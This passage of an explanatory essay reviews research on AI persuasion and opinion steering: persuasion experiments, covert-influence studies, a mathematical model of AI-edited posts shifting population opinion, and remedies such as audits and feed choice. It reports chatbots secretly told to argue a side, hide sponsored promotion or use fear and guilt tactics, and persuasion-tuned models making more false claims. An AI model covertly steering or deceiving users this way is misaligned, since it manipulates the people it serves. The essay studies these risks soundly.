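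The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Science in 2024, writes on behalf of a whole group. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Each member submits an opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

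*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and that the system's statements took account of dissenting views instead of simply appealing to the majority. Participants could prefer a statement without believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply.

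The Habermas Machine also has an objective, which is to produce statements that people endorse. People can see this objective and reject a statement, but a statement may win endorsement by being vague. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system does not inform participants and assumes that they already know the subject. If they all share a mistaken belief, the group's statement may well repeat it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think discussion should be structured to produce consensus.

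Pol.is, which is older than the Habermas Machine, groups people by how they vote on one another's statements instead of looking for a single answer, so minority views remain visible. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit, that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left more than three-quarters of the AI's paragraphs unchanged even when asked to make corrections, so many people might not check what a representative wrote for them.

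## What AI systems achieve when they try to persuade

Feeds, search engines and writing assistants influence opinion while doing other jobs. A chatbot can also argue for a view directly and answer each objection. Researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds and measured the effect. The results give an idea of what a system with a goal could achieve once it had someone's attention.

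### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points toward the chatbot's side compared with people who had no such conversation.

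The researchers also tested what made the models more persuasive. In one method, a second model learned from earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. A group without the resources of a large AI company could therefore build a very persuasive chatbot.

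Models were also more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal weaknesses. However, the models had only a few personal details and a written opinion, much less than a chatbot could learn from months of conversations.

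The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But models that made more claims also made more false ones. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a different model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A company that trained a chatbot to persuade could therefore make it less accurate without meaning to.

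Researchers disagree about how much conversation itself adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a single generic message. The results may differ because its interactive messages aimed to make people think the issue through, whereas the most effective chatbots in Hackenburg's British study mainly supplied facts.

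### Talking to voters about candidates

Opinions about well-known politicians should be harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The US conversations lasted about six minutes and moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. In Canada and Poland, support moved by around ten points, perhaps because voters there had heard less about the candidates.

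These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, but, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they had agreed to listen. A campaign has to get people's attention first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of chatbots and ordinary campaigning, counting both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. It estimates that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning, but that traditional methods are much easier to scale up. Newer models also do well once they have people's attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven of them outperformed standard campaign advertisements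 in tests on 19,145 people.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A team from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed British policies by text without knowing whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

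| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It did not significantly improve their results.

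When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from volume more than from any special insight into people. Speed mattered a lot in this setup because the humans could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply.

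The AI also persuaded people to donate money in a separate experiment. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked with the AI gave 21p more on average, and those who had talked with canvassers gave 7p more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years, but the canvassers were used to working face to face, so having to type may have put them at a disadvantage.

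*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on more demanding behaviour, such as signing a real petition with one's name and email address. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that how much a conversation changes people's opinions does not reliably predict how much it changes their actions.

Most of the change wore off. The 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. When the 2026 team asked people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months. A single conversation can have a small effect for most of a year, but an AI system would probably have to keep talking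 to people to hold them at their new position.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Goertzel's scenario depends on subtler influence, through small nudges in conversations about other topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this under conditions close to everyday use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features. The 3,160 participants, all registered voters from three US states, first used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it.

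For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. When a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot could add a sentence or two for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

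The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. They moved support for paying every adult $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the conversation. The 1-point effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On the more sensitive measure, which combines three questions, the effect of the hidden arguments only just reached statistical significance.

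The tenfold gap seems to have several causes. One is that many people never received the message. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw basic income mentioned. Adjusting for people who never received an argument for the assigned side doubles the estimated effect to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

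Fading effects and short messages probably explain much of the rest. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the adjusted estimate was 0.14, though they were not a random group. The hidden messages had a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People in the open conversation also answered the same questions right before and after it, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

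Slow steering depends largely on whether the effects of repeated nudges build up. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the bottom third but were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. This is only limited evidence against accumulation, because even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who hear the same slant several hundred times.

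People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could lose customers by persuading them covertly. That is plausible, but these people did not send significantly fewer messages during the experiment or trust the chatbot less. The open conversation made people far more suspicious, so a company whose chatbot argued harder to get a larger effect would be much easier to catch.

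### When hidden persuasion works

Secrecy alone does not make persuasion weak. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss the topic with it. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a version told to be balanced. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 and no longer significant after about nine weeks. The chatbot's aim was just as hidden as in the main experiment, but here all participants had a reason to discuss the subject.

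A shopping experiment found much larger effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide the promotion, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, but only about 15% of people reported noticing any bias. When the researchers instead labelled the sponsored books and warned people in advance, 55.5% chose one, not significantly below the 61.2% without labels or a warning.

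These people had asked the chatbot for advice on the choice it was trying to influence, and few would have had firm views on books they had never heard of. The choice also mattered little to most of them. Only about a third kept their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. Someone choosing a pension might be harder to steer.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of more serious decisions. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investing or health supplements. The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, some of whom read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. One version of the model had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. Another also had instructions to use manipulative tactics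 such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially disagreed with the position the model or cards favoured.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were themselves persuasive, so the table shows only what conversation added to a one-sided text, not the model's whole effect. On policy and investing, manipulative tactics did not significantly change how many people switched. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change, though they may not have caused it. In the health conversations, people found the model repetitive and unhelpful, possibly because of its safety training, and without manipulative tactics it did no better than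 the cards.

The effects on behaviour were smaller. On policy, 15% of people who talked with the model that had only a hidden goal offered to donate to a related cause, compared with 12% of those who read cards. Chance could explain this difference.

The experiments suggest that a hidden aim is most effective when the user brings up the subject. Salvi's shoppers and Akbulut's investors spent whole conversations on the subject of the system's hidden aim, while Velez's voters mostly talked about other things. On Velez's platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. A system trying to change views on one political issue would rarely have an opportunity, but one trying to influence purchases or investments would have one when people asked for its advice.

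A system could also steer people without mentioning the subject it wants to influence them on. The hidden instruction in Velez's experiment had the chatbot add arguments to its answers. It did not tell the chatbot to leave out facts, prefer certain sources or favour one political side across hundreds of topics. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources might have larger effects. A system with a general slant would have many more chances to influence people than one promoting a single policy, but it would also leave more evidence for anyone checking its answers.

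### From experiments to ordinary life

Most participants in these studies were paid for their attention. In the 2025 British study, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people don't mind arguing with a chatbot once they have started, but these participants had already signed up for a study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research of this kind forces people to receive the message and ignores whether they consider such outreach legitimate. Outside a study, a voter who resents a message from a campaign's chatbot can close it.

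Some of the effects were probably larger because participants had weak opinions to begin with. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have settled views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. In their experiment, though, people with strong opinions on basic income were not clearly harder to influence covertly than people with mild ones. In the US election study, a chatbot also shifted views of very familiar candidates, though only by a few points.

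Knowing that a message comes from an AI does not seem to protect people from being persuaded by it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference to persuasion, even though most participants believed the labels. Suspicion of bias may matter more, since people in an earlier experiment who thought a chatbot was politically biased were harder to persuade.

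None of these experiments had a second chatbot argue the other side, but outside an experiment a person may also hear that side from a friend, a newspaper or a rival chatbot. If both sides had equally good systems, their effects might largely cancel out. However, Chen, Kalla and Le found that persuasiveness varied among the models they tested, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies supplying the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

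Opposing arguments might not return people to where they started, either. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident even when the AI was trying to. If this holds generally, talking to two chatbots that argue opposite sides could leave a person less sure of their views. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The model with only a hidden goal moved 55% of people who were neutral or already agreed with its side of a policy much further toward that side, compared with 47% for the cards.

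## How small pushes could add up across a population

People who change their minds after one conversation with a chatbot mostly change them back within months, but in the meantime they talk to one another. If an AI system slightly alters what millions of people write, each of them reads altered messages from people they know, shifts their views a little, and then writes something that the AI alters again. Researchers can use opinion dynamics, the mathematical modelling of how people's opinions change as they hear one another, to work out when this loop would enlarge a small bias.

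### A model of stubborn people

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published one of the standard models of how opinions change in a group in 1990. In the model, each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step, the person forms a new opinion by taking a weighted average of their initial opinion and what they hear from others. The weight on the initial opinion, λ, represents the person's stubbornness.

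If a person has a stubbornness of 0.3 and an initial opinion of 0.2, and their friends' opinions average 0.6, their opinion moves to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. The next step uses the initial 0.2 again, not the new 0.48, so the original opinion keeps pulling the person back. Experiments with small groups and real-world data give the model some support.

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured how language models slant the posts they edit, added an AI between the person who expresses an opinion and the people who receive it. The AI turns an opinion x into

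f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives the original opinion. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7, a post at 0.4 comes out at 0.43 and a post at 0.9 comes out at 0.88. The formula can describe an assistant that edits the writer's post or one that explains the post to readers. In either case, the AI acts like an invisible neighbour who talks to everybody and always holds the opinion ν.

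### The long-run shift

Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced, so that each person has as much influence on others in total as others have on them. Friends who influence each other equally fit this description. The details of who knows whom then drop out of the average, and a single number is enough to follow the population. If a₀ is the average initial opinion and aₜ the average at step t, then

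aₜ₊₁ = λa₀ + (1 − λ)[maₜ + (1 − m)ν]

The average settles at a value a that this step no longer changes. Putting a on both sides and collecting terms gives

a[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] = λa₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν

Subtracting a₀ times the bracket from both sides, and then dividing by the bracket, gives the long-run shift:

a − a₀ = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × (1 − m)(ν − a₀)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − a₀), is the one-off bias, or how far the AI would move the average by editing everyone's initial opinion once. The fraction in front of it is the factor by which the network enlarges or shrinks that bias.

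With λ = 0.3, m = 0.9, ν = 0.7 and a starting average of 0.4, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Multiplying this by 0.7/0.37, or about 1.89, gives a total rise of 0.057, so the average settles near 0.457 instead of staying at 0.4 as it would without the AI. It reaches 0.421 after one step, 0.434 after two and 0.443 after three.

The factor exceeds 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. Because m is less than 1, this can happen only if people give their initial opinions less than half the weight. Only stubbornness varies in the table.

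| Stubbornness (λ) | Factor | Average settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.407 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.427 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.457 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.542 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.700 |

So whether talking to one another amplifies the AI's bias depends on how stubborn people are. If they are very stubborn, their opinions shift by less than the AI's one-off bias. With no stubbornness at all, the AI eventually brings everyone to its neutral point, wherever they began.

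*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes a case close to the last row, but in populations of AI agents that talk to one another. Each exchange adds a small upward bias to the agents' confidence in a claim, and nothing pulls them back to where they started. The group ends up almost certain of the claim even if it is false, and the starting opinions affect only how long this takes. People with convictions should be harder to move than these agents.

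Experiments on individuals can miss much of an AI's effect on a population. In the model's worked example, if the AI edited everything one person reads but nothing that anyone else reads, that person would move by 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021. If the AI edited what everybody reads, the average would move by 0.057. The experiment on one person would therefore find only 37% of the full effect.

### Simulations on real networks

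Because real social networks are unbalanced and real editing is nonlinear, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower links. They fitted a curve to the edits that Gemma, Google's open model, had made to posts on each topic. In the main simulations, 60% of users passed every post through Gemma and the others never did.

The simulated users leaned against abortion at first and stayed that way without the AI. As more of them used Gemma, which tends to make posts more favourable to abortion, average support rose. Across topics, opinion shifted more when the editing was more biased. The shift was greatest when users were not very stubborn and were almost evenly split, with the AI on the minority's side. At most, it was 8.9 times the one-off bias. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

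The figure of 8.9 is the top of a range and applies only if people are easily led. In the balanced model, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is stubbornness, so reaching 8.9 would take a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. At 0.1, people would give others' opinions nine times the weight of their own initial view. Even multiplied by 8.9, a very small bias may still be small. The follower links and the edits came from real data, but the researchers chose the users' opinions and stubbornness, so the simulations can show that amplification is possible but not how much to expect.

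The right value of λ probably varies by subject, since the experiments on feeds moved opinions on particular issues more than feelings about political parties.

### If people stop, or stop believing it

In this model, the AI is always present, and the shift it causes would fade without it. If everyone in the worked example stopped using it, the average would drift back toward 0.4, with the remaining shift shrinking by 30% at each step. After six steps, less than an eighth of the shift would be left.

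That reassuring result depends on people's initial opinions staying fixed for life. If a new generation instead grew up in the altered population and started from an average of 0.457, the same AI would move that average to about 0.503, past the midpoint. If the AI then disappeared, the average would return to 0.457, not 0.4. Goertzel had a similar worry about people who grow up with the network, but the model cannot show whether he was right.

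Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a version in which people used the AI less often when they held strong opinions. For reasons that are not obvious, the average opinion moved even further toward the AI's side, although the AI edited fewer posts. In the same version, they let people become less stubborn when the posts they read differed from their initial view. This reduced the shift, perhaps because people in the minority disagreed with most of what they read and so gave way first.

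Readers might also discount text that they think an AI has edited. If they allowed for half of the AI's pull, m would in effect rise from 0.9 to 0.95, and the long-run shift would fall by a little less than half, from 0.057 to 0.031. But readers can discount only what they notice, and most people do not notice a slight slant.

Another omission would instead make the model understate the effect of bias. In the model, editing changes what readers see but leaves the writer's own opinion alone. In the autocomplete experiments, people who wrote with a biased assistant came to agree with it more, so the bias would influence writers as well as readers.

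### When people choose their company

The model also assumes that everyone keeps listening to the same people. In practice, people leave conversations they dislike, and AI can affect whether they do. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested this on 711 Americans. In each session, groups of three or four strangers discussed a divisive topic by text for three minutes. Each person could then stay, join another group or start a new one, and the session continued for four rounds.

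Some participants wrote unaided, while others saw messages suggested by GPT-4o. In one version, the model received only the user's position, with instructions to reinforce it even if that was divisive. In the other, it received the positions of everyone in the group, with instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the conciliatory suggestions, segregation fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds, a significant difference from the sessions without AI. The one-sided suggestions did not significantly change it, although the groups' opinions grew further apart. When the researchers displayed the same conciliatory advice but let people write their own messages, segregation stayed about the same.

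About a third of participants changed groups after each round, but only 6.4% ever changed their position on the topic. People changed whom they listened to much faster than they changed their beliefs, the reverse of what the Friedkin-Johnsen model assumes. However, leaving three strangers in a chat room is easier than leaving a family or an office.

This result is encouraging in one respect, but it does not contradict the steering result. In the balanced model, the long-run shift does not depend on how segregated the network is, because the formula does not include who is connected to whom. An assistant could bring opposing camps into the same conversation and still nudge everything they wrote toward its neutral point.

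### Chatbot words in human speech

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI-edited text has changed opinion across a real population, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say this would take a large study on a live platform. Vocabulary is easier to track. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT uses especially often in 824,634 podcast episodes. They kept only unscripted conversation, so that the words they found would not come from pasted text.

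Researchers built a comparison for each word that ChatGPT favours, using other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%). It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, but did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

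Use of "delve" then fell, and by early 2026 it was 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. People had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up.

When people avoided "delve", they were doing the discounting that the model leaves out, and they overcorrected. But they could avoid it because it is a word they could recognize. A slight lean toward nuclear energy across thousands of edited posts has no such marker.

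Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how someone speaks. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", without telling them. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

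People picked up words from the chatbot about as much as they do from one another, but an unusually large number of people talk to the same chatbot. To illustrate why this matters, the researchers simulated a population in which people copy their neighbours' words and sometimes switch at random, while one speaker never changes its word. That speaker had far more effect as a hub with many connections than in a random position, and its word reached people who had never spoken to it.

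### From words to attention

Adopting a word like "mug" is far from thinking differently. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tried to address part of that gap in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*. In their first experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to be either warm or formal. Afterwards, each person discussed the work face to face with an interviewer. On average, each of their remarks contained 3.00 words that their own version of ChatGPT had used, compared with 2.79 from the version that other people had used, a difference of about one word in every five remarks.

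In the second experiment, 20 teams with 69 members in all spent 40 minutes on a puzzle while a voice assistant gave them hints at fixed times. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even though most participants did not think of it as part of the team. The type of assistant also affected how much members agreed afterwards about their strategy, an aspect of what psychologists call a shared mental model.

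However, the assistant was a set of recordings, and people naturally discuss a hint after hearing one. Riedl and colleagues accept that printed instructions would probably have similar effects, and that their experiments cannot show how common such influence is in ordinary life. The study is evidence that an AI's choice of topic carries over into human conversation, which is a step in Goertzel's argument, but 20 teams are too few to draw strong conclusions from about shared thinking.

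### Growing more alike without being steered

The best evidence of change across large numbers of people concerns how similar their writing has become. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored the complexity of each text's writing. The scores became less varied after the release in all three collections, although those of the abstracts had already been converging. Rises in AI use also predicted later falls in variety in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles.

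To test the cause more directly, the researchers had three language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. This reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%. The rewrites appeared to keep the original meaning, since 87% of them scored above 0.95 for similarity to the originals. But that score can miss changes of opinion, because two posts about abortion can share most of their content and still favour different sides. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), software was also about six percentage points less accurate at inferring an author's personal characteristics from the rewritten texts.

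*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, goes further and argues that language models are narrowing people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their style. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes the version published in March 2026 as an opinion paper. That seems fair, because much of the evidence concerns text that models produce, and much less concerns how people think after they stop using them. But the review points out that the narrowing leads toward the habits of English-speaking, wealthier people, whose writing is over-represented in the training data, rather than toward a neutral centre.

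People's writing can become more alike without shifting in a particular direction. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a language model that never changes with one that its developer keeps retraining on what its users write. Suppose one writer likes to use contractions 20% of the time and another 60%, and both end up halfway between their own preference and the language model's rate. If the language model never uses contractions and never changes, the writers end up at 10% and 30%. The gap between them halves, and their average falls from 40% to 20%. If the language model is retrained on their writing, it settles at their average of 40%, and they end up at 30% and 50%. The gap still halves, but their average stays at 40%.

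In the researchers' model, assistants that adapt to each user can preserve much of the variety among writers. The researchers also find that people may conform more than is good for everyone, because each writer gains clarity from the standard style and ignores the value of a distinctive voice to other people.

A shift in average opinion is likewise separate from a loss of variety. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, editing always brings posts closer together, by 10% when m is 0.9. If the AI's neutral point matched the population's average of 0.4, posts would become more alike but their average would not move. An assistant that added 0.03 to every post would move the average and leave the posts as far apart as before. Evidence of shrinking variety alone therefore cannot establish that anyone has been steered.

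Even a shift in average opinion would not show that a system or its owner had a goal. Gemma's neutral point on abortion may be an accident of the text it learned from, and the mathematics would be the same if a company had chosen it deliberately. Outsiders might be able to tell the difference by watching how the editing responds to readers. In the mathematical model, m and ν stay the same however readers respond, but a system or owner trying to reach a particular result would have a reason to change the editing when opinion failed to move. No published study seems to have looked for that pattern. In the case of "delve", newer language models dropped the word just as people were getting tired of it.

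## What could correct steering: rivals, user choice, audits and law

In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, the shift an AI causes fades once people stop using it. The sixth step of Goertzel's argument is that people will not stop and nobody will make the system change. But people could switch to a rival or choose a different feed, researchers could expose the slant, and governments could forbid it. For the argument to hold, all of these must fail often enough for the steering to continue.

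### Moving to a rival

Competition works against steering when people notice it, dislike it and have a better alternative. Most participants in the experiments on writing assistants and biased search results did not notice the steering. People also enjoy some kinds of steering, such as flattery, so a company that removed these could lose customers to one that kept them.

Models from different companies also lean the same way on many topics, so a dissatisfied user who switches may find a similar slant. Radsch (2026) writes in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Google are building AI into devices, browsers and office software that people already use, and that they set the defaults. She wants more competition, but also laws that ban cognitive manipulation and require AI agents to act in their users' interest.

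*Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), an essay in Reason from the Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, also warns about a dominant model but proposes openness as the remedy. It argues that people should be able to compare models side by side and take their data with them when they leave. The two organisations offered $1 million in grants for open-source projects, such as a public log of a model's answers that nobody could secretly alter. Comparing models would reveal a slant in one of them, but not a slant they all shared.

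### Changing the feed

In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X in 2023, 76% of participants said they had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% said they had been using the chronological one. So a sizeable minority of users will switch from the default feed when the alternative is a tab in the app.

Platforms can make the choice much less convenient. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not profile users, and to make it easy to reach. In September 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, arguing that Facebook and Instagram made this feed hard to find and went back to the profiled one whenever a user reopened the app. As Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design*, an Amsterdam court agreed on 2 October. The court said that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue", and ordered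 Meta to remember the choice.

Bits of Freedom had wanted the change before the national election later that month. Meta said it would need at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the election, which would have been before it had made the change. It took about three months and changed the apps on 6 January 2026, well after the vote. An appeals court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has made a similar complaint about YouTube.

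The number of Dutch users who have switched does not seem to be public. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, was still looking for contractors to find out how often people use such controls. Switching does not remove the accounts that the algorithm led users to follow.

### Feeds made by outsiders

The social network Bluesky lets anyone build a feed for others to use. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that when a user opens one of these custom feeds, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a program that the feed's creator runs, and the program returns a ranked list of posts. Researchers call such outside services middleware. In theory, a newspaper and a civil rights group could each rank the same posts by their own standards, and no single company would decide what everybody sees.

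Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky. They used likes to estimate how many subscribers each feed had, because Bluesky does not reveal who has saved or read a feed. Only 49,069 feeds had any likes, and the median among those was three. 121 of them had more than 1,000 likes.

All the custom feeds together had about 1.3 million likes, and the researchers found 33 million accounts on Bluesky, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked a custom feed. More people may read these feeds, since users can save a feed without liking it. Bluesky users also have less reason to look for an alternative than users of other networks, because their default feed is chronological.

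The creators of Bluesky's custom feeds are unpaid, and most of their feeds only match keywords. Keyword matching works well for finding posts on a topic such as gardening, but it is a weak rival to a large platform's personalised ranking. Creators also lack Bluesky's detailed data on readers' behaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that SkyFeed hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, so thousands of feeds depended on one service.

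Other tools rerank a feed inside the user's browser, as the software in the Piccardi and Stray experiments did. These tools don't need the platform's permission, but they can reorder only the posts the platform has already picked. They also take effort to use. *PILOT* (2025) describes a small study of feed controls in which nine of ten people used buttons on individual posts, but only four wrote a request in their own words. One participant wanted "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

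Opting out helps less than it might seem to, because people who opt out still read posts that the AI has edited for others. In the worked example from the balanced model, an AI that edited everyone's posts moved average opinion by 0.057. If a random 24% of people stopped using it, the shift would still be about 0.045, and the opinions of those who opted out would move too.

### What outsiders can detect

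Audits could catch slants that users miss, because a slant too slight to notice in one message may be obvious across a thousand. The audit of Grok's explanations traced a slant to a single guideline because X had published the feature's instructions. But the researchers had to imitate the feature through xAI's developer interface, and only the company can confirm that the real one behaves the same way.

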